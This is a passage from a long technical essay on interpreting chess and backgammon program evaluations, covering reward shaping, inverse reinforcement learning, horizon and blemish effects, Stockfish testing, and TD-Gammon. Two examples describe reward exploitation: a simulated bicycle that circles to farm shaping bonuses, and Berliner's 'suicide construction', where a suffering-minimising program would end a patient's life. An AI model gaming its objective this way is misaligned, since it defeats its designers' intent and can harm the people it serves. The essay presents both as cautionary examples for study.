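The example should not count too heavily against accurate prediction. Network 1's mistake loses 0.006 of a win, and a network's mistake can't lose more than the sum of its two errors, here 0.007. Small errors can therefore lead to the wrong move only when the moves are nearly equal. Network 2's errors are large enough that, if they pointed in the wrong directions, it could choose a move that is worse by 0.346. Its scores are also poorly suited to games with dice, because a program that averages over rolls needs the sizes of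 the scores to be about right, not just their order.

The differences between a program's scores for the available moves therefore show what it favours. Network 2 plays move A and Network 1 does not, even though Network 2 gives A a much lower score than Network 1 does, so the lower score does not show that Network 2 disfavours the kind of position that A leads to.

A tuner can also keep improving the fit after play has stopped improving. The Deep Thought team tuned its program to agree with grandmasters' moves and found that the best settings came before agreement peaked. In the first Crafty experiment, the score fell from 51% after 300 rounds to 44.6% after 500, then rose to 49.5% after 600. The recovery makes a lasting decline doubtful, but the later rounds brought no gain.

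### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, have studied a related question about rewards. A reward is the number a program receives for a single step. A value is the expected total reward from a position onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. In chess, the reward is normally zero until the game ends, and the evaluation function estimates the value.

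Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which changes to the rewards leave the best behaviour the same. Multiplying them all by a positive number is one. The other is to choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much each later reward counts compared with the one before it. Over a whole sequence of steps, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. With γ = 1, this requires a potential of zero at the end. This changes the total reward by the same amount for every course of action from the starting state, so the best course of action stays the same.

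Without the subtraction, an agent can learn to collect bonuses instead of reaching the goal. Klassen's 2016 slides on the paper describe a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the start. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and each step forward earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then earn 1 in total, and the bicycle can repeat them forever. With a potential, the step back also loses 3, so the total is −2, the same as with no bonus.

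Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the rewards can make the program's behaviour worse in some environment, unless one assumes more about how the environment works. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) later strengthened this part of the result. Lu (2011), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended potentials to games with several players, where they leave the Nash equilibria unchanged. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.)

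It would be a mistake to apply the theorem directly to an evaluation function. Adding a potential to the rewards lowers the value of each state by Φ(s), which can put the states in a different order. Suppose a player can move to X or Y, there is no reward for the move itself, and γ = 1. Now add a potential of 0.5 for X and zero for Y and the current state:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.6 | 0.4 |
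| New reward for moving there | 0.5 | 0 |
| New value | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| New reward plus new value | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The player still chooses X, because the reward for the move makes up for the lower value, but someone looking only at the new values would think the player preferred Y. If the potential equaled the original value, the new values would all be zero, but the best moves would not change. This makes a value function hard to interpret without knowing the rewards that go with it. A chess engine has no rewards along the way to make up the difference, so if a programmer subtracted 0.5 from the evaluation of X, the engine would switch to Y.

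### What behaviour reveals about rewards

The reverse problem is to infer rewards from behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) calculated how much uncertainty about the rewards remains even with unlimited data of different kinds. Perfect play leaves a great deal of uncertainty, because a player who always chooses the best move never shows how much better it was than the alternatives. The observer therefore can't rule out rewards that agree about the best moves and disagree about everything else.

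A player who makes mistakes can reveal more. In one common model, the chance of choosing an option falls smoothly as the option gets worse, so the frequency of each mistake shows how costly it is. The same applies when people compare two sequences of events with total rewards G₁ and G₂:

P(choosing the second) = exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)]

With β = 1, people choose an option that is better by 1 about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 2 about 88% of the time. An observer can use these percentages to work out how much better each option is. If people never made mistakes, both figures would be 100%, and the observer would learn only the order of the options. Skalse and colleagues point out that the order alone is not enough to find the best behaviour when outcomes depend on chance, for the same reason as in backgammon. Working out the size of the differences depends on people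 making mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes, which they rarely do.

Some of the ambiguity does no harm until the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and 0 for the two outcomes, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5 all average 5, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the rules change so that the first outcome always follows, the action is worth 10, 0 or 5, depending on which rewards were chosen. Skalse and colleagues proved that rewards that fit the training environment perfectly can have any average value wherever the probabilities have changed. Their result assumes that rewards may depend on the outcome as well as the action. The castled king and its shelter are a similar case, since the three pairs of weights were equivalent until the two terms no longer occurred together.

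A later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), analyzes which wrong assumptions about the player these methods can tolerate. It concludes that nobody can realistically remove all the ambiguity and error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Chess programmers can look up their engine's weights instead of inferring them from its moves, but the values alone don't show which weights the training games determined.

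### What a reader can compare

The difference in score between two whole positions is safer to interpret than a single weight, provided that both positions resemble the training data. In the example of the castled king, all three pairs of weights score a position with both features 30 centipawns above one with neither. The pairs differ in how much castling adds on its own, because no training position had castling without the other feature. If several sets of weights produce the same score for each training position, any sum or difference of those scores is also the same across the sets.

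Readers can interpret related terms as a group. The two weights added up to 30 in every version, so "a castled king with its shelter is worth 30" is a sound reading even though neither weight means anything alone. The two factors in Crafty's king safety also made sense only as a pair. A programmer who suspects an overlap can look for terms that often occur together in the training positions, then work out what the group contributes to a few typical scores.

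Repeating the fit helps show which individual weights to trust. Between runs, Gomboc and colleagues changed the starting values, the sample of positions and the amount of search. In the last run, the bonuses for a rook on an open file and on the seventh rank, which are normally 24 and 30 in Crafty, again rose to between 35 and 40. The factor for pieces close to the enemy king again settled near 125. These weights probably reflect something consistent in the experts' judgements.

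The factor for blocked pawns, by contrast, stayed near 100 for about 2,200 rounds of the last run and then fell for the next 1,000, with no clear effect on the match results. The researchers concluded that Crafty would probably play about equally well with a wide range of values. But Hyatt had chosen his own value to keep Crafty out of blocked positions against people, who handle them better than the program does. Matches between two versions of Crafty could not test whether the penalty helped against people.

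Repeated fits need different starting values, because a tuner that always starts at (50, 0) will return (40, −10) every time. They also need new games. A weight that stays stable across these fits may still be a proxy. If poisoned pawns explain Texel's penalty for a queen on b7, the penalty should recur across fits, because each new batch of games will contain more poisoned pawns.

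## From scores to played moves

Even a weight that comes out the same in every fit does not determine the engine's move. The engine applies the weight to the positions where its search stops, so the same bonus can favour one move in a shallow search and a different move in a deeper one.

In an invented position, there is one open file and each side has a single rook. The evaluation function adds 40 centipawns for a white rook on the open file, subtracts 40 for a black one, and scores everything else as equal. White can either put the rook on the file at once (move A) or play a bishop to a square that covers the far end of the file, the only place where Black's rook can enter it (move B). Depth counts each side's move separately.

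| Depth | After A | After B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White's rook is on the file: +40 | Neither rook is on the file: 0 | A |
| 2 | Black's rook joins it: 40 − 40 = 0 | Black's rook can't enter safely: 0 | Tie |
| 3 | Both rooks are still there: 0 | White's rook takes the file: +40 | B |

If the bonus is w, A scores w more than B at depth one and w less at depth three. Doubling the bonus therefore doubles A's lead at depth one and B's lead at depth three. Someone watching the program play B would see a bishop move and have little reason to suspect a rook bonus.

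### The horizon effect

The point where the search stops can also make a program appear to prefer to delay bad outcomes. Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect and, in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), traced it to the interaction between the evaluation function and the rules for ending the search.

ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* reprints an example from a doctoral thesis, in which Black's pawns are about to win a white bishop on a4. A human player sees at once that the bishop is lost, but early programs looked only about three half-moves (single moves by one side) ahead.

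Suppose such a program plays White and follows the three half-moves with a quiescence search of captures. If White plays an ordinary move, a black pawn traps the bishop, White moves something else, and the quiescence search finds the capture of the bishop. With Klein's piece values, the score is −320. If White instead pushes a pawn to attack a black rook, Black takes the pawn and White makes another move, which ends the three half-moves. The quiescence search doesn't include the move that traps the bishop because it isn't a capture, so the score is only −100.

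The program gives up the pawn because −100 is better than −320, not because any term in the evaluation function rewards delay. On its next turn the bishop is still doomed, and if another pawn can attack something, the program may give that one up too. White then loses two pawns and a bishop, or 520 centipawns, instead of the 320 it would have lost by accepting the loss of the bishop.

In 1992 Tony Marsland, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, still called the horizon effect "an unresolved defect of chess programs". A deeper search only moves the horizon, but it can help diagnose a particular case. If the program stops offering pawns once its search is deep enough to show that the bishop is lost either way, the search limit caused the offers.

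### Two kings against one

A program can also delay a win. Samuel ran into this with a version of his checkers program that stored the positions it had met and their search scores. Two kings against one is a win from almost every position. Once the program had stored all these positions with winning scores, every move would lead to another winning score. Only one move might lead directly to the win, but the scores would not distinguish it from moves that wasted time.

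Samuel's solution was to shrink each score slightly every time the search passed it back by one half-move. Suppose a win scores 1,000 and shrinks by 1 per half-move:

| Situation | Game ends in 5 half-moves | Game ends in 9 half-moves | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | +995 | +991 | The faster win |
| Losing | −995 | −991 | The slower loss |

The program now heads for the win when it is ahead and delays when it is behind. Unlike the pawn offers, the delay is deliberate, because the program has found the loss and the slower route gives the opponent more chances to go wrong. This tendency comes from the rule for passing scores back through the search, and it too is absent from the weights. Samuel considered this "direction sense" very important even without learning, and wrote that several of his early learning experiments had failed for lack of it.

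Stockfish later used a similar correction. A copy of its 2022 source code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, multiplies the score by

(195 − n) / 211

where n is the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move. (A player can claim a draw when n reaches 100.) A raw score of 300 becomes 277 when n is 0 but only 206 when n is 50. Suppose White can reach a position with a raw score of 300 and n at 50, or push a pawn and reach one with a raw score of 280 and n at 0. The second comes out at 259, so the engine pushes the pawn even though its weights rate the resulting position 20 units lower. When Stockfish is losing, the same factor pulls its score up towards zero, which favours moves that leave the pawns alone.

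### The blemish effect

Berliner found another cause of delay in BKG, a backgammon program he began developing in 1974. In backgammon, two players race their men around the board in opposite directions, and a player can hit an opposing man that stands alone and send it back. For each roll of the dice, BKG scored the position after every legal play and picked the best. It looked no further, so a search horizon can't explain the delay.

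At first BKG had one set of weights for all positions in which the two sides could still hit each other. Berliner then divided these positions into classes, each with its own weights. Berliner (1977), in *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon*, reported that this improved its play but caused problems at the borders between classes. BKG would not accept temporary danger to move to the next class unless it had no safe alternative. It also tended not to release trapped enemy men to enter a race in which it stood better, because the new class's weights gave the trap no value.

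If the score jumps at a border and the program can control when it crosses, it will cross as soon as possible when the jump is favourable and as late as possible when it is not. Berliner (1979) named this the blemish effect in *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains*.

His chess example is an evaluation function that rewards a king in the corner until the material on the board falls below a fixed amount, then rewards a king in the centre. Suppose White's king is in the corner, which is worth +40 above that amount and −40 below it. One more trade of rooks will take the material below it, and White can avoid the trade only by moving the rook to a worse square, which lowers the score by 30. In the second row of the table, the king's value falls steadily from +40 to −40 as pieces leave the board, instead of jumping. In this position it has reached 0, and the trade would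 lower it to −8.

| Value of the king's position | Avoid the trade | Make the trade | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps at the border | +40 − 30 = +10 | −40 | Avoid |
| Falls steadily | 0 − 30 = −30 | −8 | Trade |

Because the score jumps where the two sets of weights meet, White damages its own position to postpone an endgame that is coming anyway. Someone who saw this might wrongly conclude that the program values its rook too highly or dislikes endgames.

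Berliner therefore replaced fixed borders with multipliers he called application coefficients, which change slowly from move to move. Examples are the stage of the game and the size of the winning side's lead. Stockfish follows the same principle when it blends middlegame and endgame weights. Berliner (1980) adds in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* that the exact shape of the transition did not seem to matter much.

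The last version of BKG before the change solved 45% of the problems in an intermediate textbook, and BKG 9.7 solved 66%. When the two played each other, BKG 9.7 scored 64%. In July 1979 BKG 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in an exhibition match. But BKG 9.7 also contained eight more months of work, including new backgammon knowledge, so these results don't measure the effect of smoothness alone. The old errors are better evidence for Berliner's explanation because they occurred at the borders, where it predicts them.

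Smoothness reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. In *Dev Builds » 20170518-0119*, the Stockfish developer snicolet (2017) described a problem that arose when Stockfish was attacking the enemy king on one side of the board. Danger to the king counted only in the middlegame score, so an even trade on the other side lowered the value of the attack just by bringing the endgame closer. The fix was to count a fraction of the danger in the endgame score too.

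Under the formulas in the 2022 code, king danger of 2,000 points produces a middlegame penalty of 977 units and an endgame penalty of 125. If a trade moves the game a tenth of the way towards the endgame, the penalty falls by about 85 units, compared with 98 if there were no endgame penalty. The engine therefore still has some reason to avoid the trade.

The remedy also had a side effect when the danger was small. The middlegame penalty depends on the square of the danger, while the endgame penalty is the danger divided by 16, so the endgame penalty is larger for any danger below 256. A danger of 128, for example, costs 4 units in the middlegame and 8 in the endgame, although the developers wanted king safety to matter more in the middlegame. Next Chess Move's *Raise kingDanger threshold and adjust constant term #2087* records a 2019 change that removed some of these penalties by making the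 engine ignore more of the small dangers.

Berliner also warned about terms that multiply two features. His example is a program designed to minimise suffering, defined as the intensity of pain times its duration. If the pain is hard to relieve, the program can make the product zero by ending the patient's life, even if another term gives survival a large value. The product of two features that each range from 0 to 50 can reach 2,500, which may outweigh everything else. He called this a "suicide construction" and prevented it by fixing one of the two features at its value before the move.

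### Contempt

Programmers sometimes build a tendency into an engine's play on purpose. One example is contempt, a setting that makes the engine avoid draws, usually for games against opponents expected to be weaker. In the simplest form of contempt, the search scores a draw slightly below 0 for the engine.

Suppose an engine can repeat the position for a draw or play on with a score of −15. With contempt at 0, it takes the draw, since 0 is better than −15. With contempt at 20, the draw scores −20, so the engine plays on. Playing on can make sense against an opponent rated 100 points lower, because the engine's expected score from the ratings is 0.64 per game, and a draw is worth only 0.5. Against an equal opponent, the engine is more likely to turn draws into losses.

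Stockfish's developers tested a version from October 2018 against Stockfish 7, 8 and 9 at different contempt values. They report in *Useful data*, a page on the project's wiki, that contempt "worked rather well" in versions from that period.

Contempt is much easier to identify than the blemish effect because it has a name, a value and a known purpose. A reader can set it to zero and see whether the engine starts accepting draws. But a reader who looked only at the evaluation function's weights would miss it, as they would miss Samuel's shrinking scores.

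### Testing a term by playing matches

The most direct way to learn what a term does is ablation, which here means playing the engine with the term against the engine without it. Stockfish's developers do this on Fishtest. According to the *Fishtest faq*, most changes go through a first stage of fast games, and only those that pass go on to a second stage of slower games.

Fishtest does not fix the number of games in advance. It uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses about how many Elo a change is worth, e₀ and e₁. After each batch of games, it updates the log-likelihood ratio:

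LLR = ln [ P(results if the change is worth e₁) / P(results if it is worth e₀) ]

The change passes if the LLR reaches +2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. At those limits, the results are 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, which keeps the chance of either kind of error at about 5%. To calculate the ratio, Fishtest has to estimate unknown quantities, such as the share of draws, from the games.

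Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the usual pairs of hypotheses. For a change that should make Stockfish stronger, they are 0 and 2 Elo in fast games and 0.5 and 2.5 in slower ones. A "simplification", which removes or shortens code, only has to avoid making the engine weaker, so its hypotheses are −1.75 and 0.25. In 2018 and 2019, they were −3 and 1. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest now states its hypotheses in normalized Elo, which accounts for how much results vary.

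The bounds determine how much a passed simplification can have cost. These are the approximate chances of passing with the older bounds, assuming that the change has the same effect in fast and slow games:

| True effect of the removal | Passes one stage | Passes both stages |
|---|---|---|
| −3 Elo | 5% | 0.3% |
| −2 Elo | 19% | 3% |
| −1 Elo | 50% | 25% |
| 0 | 81% | 66% |
| +1 Elo | 95% | 90% |

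A removal that weakens the engine by 1 Elo therefore passes testing a quarter of the time. Programmers of weaker engines use wider bounds (the wiki suggests −10 and 0), so a term removed as "useless" from one of those engines may have been worth several Elo.

### Elo values for named terms

In November 2020 a developer added estimates of what each part of the king-danger formula was worth to Stockfish's code. FauziAkram (2020), in *Elo Worth in King Danger*, hoped that they would help with simplifications and tuning. The 2022 copy of the code still contains them. These are eight of the twelve, with the points of danger each adds or removes:

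| Term | Points of danger | Estimated worth in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent has no queen | −873 | 24 |
| Weakly defended squares near the king | +183 each | 15 |
| Enemy pieces attacking the area around the king | Depends on their number and type | 10 |
| A knight and the king defend the same square | −100 | 5 |
| Defended squares on the king's side of the board | −4 each | 5 |
| Checks the opponent could not give safely | +148 each | 4 |
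| Pieces shielding the king from a long-range attacker | +98 each | 2 |
| Attacks on squares next to the king | +69 each | 0.5 |

A term's weight is a poor guide to how much the term matters for strength. A defended square counts for 4 points but the term is worth about 5 Elo, while an attack on a square next to the king counts for 69 points and the term is worth about 0.5 Elo. One reason may be that a side usually defends several squares around its king, so the small weight applies many times in almost every position. Another may be that other terms already measure most of what the attack count measures.

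FauziAkram's note gives no game counts, so the smallest values may not differ from zero. In a similar test of Stockfish's search, VandeVondele (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121*, switched off one feature at a time and played 60,000 games for each, with an error of about 1.8 Elo. Halving the error takes four times as many games, so an error of 0.5 Elo would take nearly 800,000 games for each feature.

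The Elo value of a part also depends on the rest of the engine. VandeVondele repeated the measurements in January 2020 with 20,000 games each. Chess Engines Diary (2020) reports that the value of futility pruning had risen from about 30 Elo to about 50. Errors of 1.8 and 3 Elo are too small to explain the increase.

Endgame tables, by contrast, became less useful to Stockfish. These tables give an engine the exact result of every position with six or fewer pieces. *Useful data* reports that they added 16.2 Elo to Stockfish 10 but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15. The tables were just as accurate as before, but the engine had become much better at playing endgames without them.

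A group of terms can be worth far more than any one of them. Adam Kulju, the programmer of the engine Willow, reports in his post *How much elo is a good king safety function worth?* that Willow gained about 50 to 60 Elo from a basic king-safety function. The figure comes from games between versions of Willow, so it isn't directly comparable with Stockfish's values.

### What happened when developers removed terms

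One of the best-documented removals is that of a small term in the king-danger formula, which lowered the danger when a bishop and the king defended the same square. In September 2019 a developer tried several larger weights for the term, and all of them made Stockfish weaker. Another developer then added a broader term that counted all the defended squares on the king's side. In November, 31m059 removed the bishop term, and the change passed both stages (31m059, 2019, *Dev Builds » 20191123-2334*).

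Another simplification, by mstembera (2018) in *Dev Builds » 20180510-2136*, made the formula count every piece shielding the king, including enemy pieces, instead of only pinned ones. The largest removal came in July 2023, when the developers deleted the entire hand-written evaluation. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* gives the results of three tests.

The Elo differences in the first four rows below are calculated from wins and losses, with rough 95% margins. A plus sign means the simplified version did better.

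| Change | Games | Wins | Losses | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop term removed, fast games | 22,209 | 4,920 | 4,800 | +1.9 ± 3.0 |
| Bishop term removed, slower games | 152,107 | 24,658 | 24,743 | −0.2 ± 1.0 |
| All shielding pieces counted, fast games | 145,781 | 29,368 | 29,478 | −0.3 ± 1.1 |
| All shielding pieces counted, slower games | 76,398 | 11,272 | 11,232 | +0.2 ± 1.3 |
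| Hand-written evaluation removed, first test | 100,000 | 24,916 | 25,592 | −2.35 ± 1.1 |
| Hand-written evaluation removed, second test | 100,000 | 25,010 | 25,512 | −1.74 ± 1.0 |
| Hand-written evaluation removed, third test | 100,000 | 25,673 | 26,162 | −1.70 ± 0.9 |

The bishop term contributed little once the broader, overlapping term was there. Nobody reported a test of removing it before then, so we can't tell whether it was already useless in September or became redundant when the broader term was added.

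The change to shielding pieces had also failed an earlier test, which mstembera had entered by mistake as a test for an improvement worth up to 5 Elo. It failed after 12,338 games, having lost slightly more than it won. The two outcomes are consistent because the change added no worthwhile strength and the longer tests detected no loss.

Removing the hand-written evaluation caused the only clear loss in the table, 2 Elo, and the developers removed it anyway. It took up about a quarter of Stockfish's code and by then scored only positions in which one side was far ahead on material. The developers still considered it probably the best evaluation of its kind. The loss was small because the neural network scored the other positions, so it is almost no evidence of whether the hand-written weights were good. The removal came in version 16.1 according to Stockfish's release notes, but in version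 16 according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

Removing a term also makes the engine slightly faster, which can hide the strength lost with the term's chess knowledge. *Useful data* estimates that each 1% of extra speed adds about 2.1 Elo in fast games and 1.4 in slower ones. If a term adds 2 Elo through chess knowledge but slows the engine by 1%, removing it will make almost no difference in a fast match. A programmer can separate the two effects by having the engine still calculate the term but multiply it by zero.

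### Equal strength and different style

When a removal passes with a difference near zero, the term adds no strength that the test can detect, but it may still affect how the engine plays. For example, two versions can each score 50 points in 100 games against the same opponent, one with 40 wins, 20 draws and 40 losses and the other with 10 wins, 80 draws and 10 losses. The two versions have the same Elo, but the first takes far more risks.

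CPW-Engine is a small engine that the Chess Programming Wiki uses to teach programming. Its programmers added terms that reward attacks on squares near the enemy king. According to the wiki, the engine stayed at roughly the same strength but became "much more entertaining to watch". The wiki gives no count of attacks or sacrifices to support this impression, but it is what one would expect if the new terms led to more attacks that gained about as many points as they lost.

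The same kind of match can be used to measure a change in style, but the data needed are the moves rather than the results. A programmer could first give both versions the same few thousand positions, at the same search depth, and count how often they choose different moves. The match games would then show whether those differences form a consistent disposition. For the bishop term in Stockfish, the programmer could compare how often each version traded off a bishop that was defending its king. The 174,316 games in the two removal tests would be more than enough for that, but 31m059 reported only wins, losses and draws.

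## TD-Gammon and preferences found through play

People discover some of a program's preferences only by watching it play. The best-known case is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. It learned by playing against itself. With three common opening rolls, it favoured a move that experts had avoided for decades, and most of them later changed their minds about it.

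### The backgammon needed

Each player has 15 men on a track of 24 points and rolls two dice to move them. A double counts as four moves of the same number. A player's men travel from that player's 24-point down to the 1-point and then off the board, and the opponent's men travel the other way. The first player to take off all 15 men wins. At the start, each player has two men on the 24-point, five on the 13-point, three on the 8-point and five on the 6-point. Points 1 to 6 are the player's home board.

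Two or more men on a point "make" that point, and the opponent can't land there. A lone man is a blot, which the opponent can hit and send back to the far end. Players therefore try to make several points close together, which can trap the opponent's men behind them.

A player who takes off every man before the opponent has taken off any wins a gammon, which counts double. (A triple win, called a backgammon, is rare.) The equity of a position is the average number of points a player can expect from it:

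equity = P(win) + 2P(win a gammon) − P(loss) − 2P(lose a gammon)

An ordinary game is worth one point and a gammon is worth two. A player who wins an ordinary game 40% of the time, wins a gammon 15%, loses an ordinary game 33% and loses a gammon 12% has an equity of 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.33 − 0.24, or +0.13 points. The rules set the point values, so a program only has to learn the four probabilities.

### From the raw board to TD-Gammon

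The network in Tesauro's 1992 paper received only the raw board, with no inputs for concepts a player would use, such as a blockade. It had four inputs for each colour on each point. Three of them stood for one, two and three men, and the fourth gave the number beyond three. Besides these 192 inputs, six more covered men waiting to re-enter after a hit, men already off the board, and whose turn it was, for a total of 198.

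The inputs fed 40 hidden units, which fed four outputs for the probabilities in the equity formula. Tesauro set the network's weights, about 8,000 of them, to random values and trained it with TD(λ). The network played both sides, scoring every legal move on each turn and choosing the best for the side to play. Its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play.

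After 200,000 training games, this network won 66.2% of 10,000 games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems. Tesauro had also trained networks with the same inputs to copy a human expert's choices in more than 15,000 positions, and the best of those won 59.4%. Boyan (1992) programmed the method independently and confirmed Tesauro's results.

The versions that followed were called TD-Gammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how Tesauro added hand-made inputs from his earlier program, Neurogammon. These inputs covered expert concepts such as the strength of a blockade and the chance of being hit. Version 2.0 also had much more training and a two-ply search, which looks one move further ahead.

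| Version | Opponents | Games | Result in points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | Top players at the 1992 World Cup | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

The matches were too short to measure strength precisely. Each game is worth at least one point, so luck alone would typically shift the total of 40 games between equal players by six points or more. Robertie, a former world champion, also studied the moves and judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans.

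### Splitting and slotting

A player who opens with 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 normally uses the larger number to bring a man down from the 13-point. The disagreement is about how to play the 1. "Slotting" moves a man from the 6-point to the 5-point and leaves a blot there, in the hope of adding a second man next turn. "Splitting" moves one of the two back men from the 24-point to the 23-point, which gives them a better chance of escaping or making a point further forward. These three rolls begin a fifth of all games, since the opening roll is never a double and the other 15 rolls are equally likely.

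The slot is a gamble on the 5-point, the most valuable point to make early. According to *Backgammon Openings* (Keith, 2006), the opponent hits the blot with 15 of the 36 rolls, which sends it back 20 points. If the opponent misses, a player who opened with 2-1 can cover the blot with 28 of the 36 rolls. If we ignore anything else the opponent might do, the slot succeeds about 45% of the time (21/36 × 28/36).

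For about 30 years, experts almost always slotted. In 1992 Robertie published an article in which TD-Gammon's analysis favored splitting. A few top players tried it, did well in tournaments, and others followed. By 1995, Tesauro wrote, slotting had "virtually disappeared from tournament competition". But in the games that Keith sampled from an internet server between 1994 and 2004, mostly between advanced players and experts, people still slotted 36% of the time with 2-1, 20% with 4-1 and 24% with 5-1.

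### Could anyone have read this from the weights?

Tesauro examined the weights of the raw-board network of 1992, but not those of the versions that made TD-Gammon famous. He published a picture of the weights into two of its 40 hidden units, both of which raised the network's estimate of Black's chances.

The first unit looked like a race detector. Its weights for Black's men were negative and grew steadily along the track. Men that Black had taken off the board raised its output, and men that White had taken off lowered it. The second unit looked like an attack detector. It had strong positive weights for points made in Black's home board and for White men waiting to re-enter, and positive weights for White blots. Points that White held in Black's home board lowered its output.

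Nobody had programmed the concepts of races or attacks into the network, so this is good evidence that it learned useful features by itself. It is weaker evidence about what the network favoured, because Tesauro interpreted the units from their weights alone, without switching them off to see what changed, and 38 other units also fed the outputs.

Suppose White must choose between splitting and slotting. Both plays move one man by one point, so a race detector should barely distinguish them. The attack detector should, if anything, count against splitting. White's 24-point is Black's 1-point, so the split breaks up a White point in Black's home board and leaves two blots there, while the slot leaves only one blot. Yet Tesauro observed that the self-taught raw-board networks already preferred to split. The other units, or details of the weights on those points, must have outweighed the effects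 expected from the two readable units.

The preference for splitting appeared both in the raw-board networks and in the later versions with hand-made inputs, so those inputs can't be its only source. Tesauro did not report the other well-known move appearing in both kinds of network.

### Sylvester's double four

In the final of the 1988 backgammon World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4. He moved two men from the 8-point to the 4-point, hitting a blot, and two from the 11-point to the 7-point. Three world-class commentators approved of the play.

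TD-Gammon later chose the same first half of the move, but used the other two fours to advance two back men from the 21-point to the 17-point. This contradicted two expert views of the time, that the 21-point was a better place for a defensive pair than the 17-point and that the 7-point was a better block than the 11-point. TD-Gammon's analysis rated its own move nearly a tenth of a point higher. Tesauro concluded that the 17-point was in general a much better defensive point than most players had realised, but one position is limited evidence for such a general claim.

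### When a program judges its own choice

Both verdicts came from rollouts, which *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) describes. The program plays a position out to the end many times with different dice, choosing the moves for both sides, and records the points won or lost each time. The average estimates the position's equity. To compare two moves, an analyst rolls out the position after each.

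Using games played by TD-Gammon to support its preference for splitting is only partly circular. The rules decide who wins each game, so a wrong score for the starting position has no direct effect. But the program's mistakes during the games do affect the result. If it plays badly after a slot, slotting will look worse in the rollout than it is. The opponent's mistakes may not make up for this, because the two sides face different problems.

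There was some reason to suspect such a bias, because a program that always splits rarely sees the positions that follow a slot and has less chance to learn how to play them. Magriel, whom Keith quotes, wrote that slotting leads to "more difficult games". In his 1992 paper, Tesauro noticed a similar problem in networks that copied an expert, which played toward complicated blocking positions they couldn't evaluate. The self-taught networks at least learned to handle the positions their own style produced, but learning this way makes a program's evaluations of styles it avoids doubtful.

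Tesauro's defence was practical. Players had already used a commercial program called Expert Backgammon extensively and found its rollouts reliable in most ordinary positions, even though it didn't play at expert level.

Noise is a separate problem. By Keith's figures for the opening, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If two plays are each tested over 5,000 games, the 95% margin on the difference between them is about ±0.05 points, or less if the program corrects for lucky dice. Several thousand games could therefore establish a difference of nearly a tenth of a point, as with Sylvester's roll, but could not reliably establish a difference of a hundredth.

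Splitting and slotting turned out to differ by that smaller amount. Keith rolled out the openings with the free program GNU Backgammon, at its highest level and without the doubling cube. The gammon figures include the rare triple losses.

| Roll | Play | Games won | Gammons lost | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Split | 49.96% | 13.19% | +0.0045 |
| 2-1 | Slot | 50.58% | 14.18% | +0.0088 |
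| 4-1 | Split | 49.84% | 13.48% | +0.0024 |
| 4-1 | Slot | 50.00% | 14.48% | −0.0063 |
| 5-1 | Split | 50.06% | 13.11% | +0.0056 |
| 5-1 | Slot | 49.76% | 13.48% | −0.0031 |

TD-Gammon's choice is still better for 4-1 and 5-1, by less than a hundredth of a point. For 2-1, slotting is ahead again, and Keith reported in 2006 that most experts favoured it again. A 2-1 brings a man down from the 13-point to exactly six points behind the slot, where it is well placed to cover the blot or hit back. The man brought down with a 4-1 is easier for the opponent to hit, and it already offers several ways to make a point without the slot.

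The best play also depends on what a gammon is worth. With 4-1, slotting wins slightly more games but loses more gammons, so it becomes the better play in the last game of a match, where a gammon gains nothing extra. With 2-1, splitting is better when a player mainly needs to avoid losing a gammon.

eXtreme Gammon (2011), the maker of a later program, published an opening book based on its users' rollouts, and this too gives different answers for different match scores. When the player to move needs four points and the opponent needs five, eXtreme Gammon's *Opening at 4 away* puts slotting ahead by 0.0087 with 2-1, with margins of about 0.003 on each equity. When the opponent needs only one point, eXtreme Gammon puts splitting ahead by 0.034. "TD-Gammon prefers splitting" is therefore a statement about a program that counts every point equally.

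The result for the double four is less likely to be noise, since its margin is about ten times as large as the differences in the table. But it is also less well checked, because Tesauro's evidence was TD-Gammon's own rollout. An early program's result can be clear and still be wrong. *Wiggins's Boards, Blots, and Double Shots* reports that positions from a book that had relied on Jellyfish, an older program, were rechecked with eXtreme Gammon, the strongest of four programs in a 2010 comparison. The two programs' results differed dramatically for three positions.

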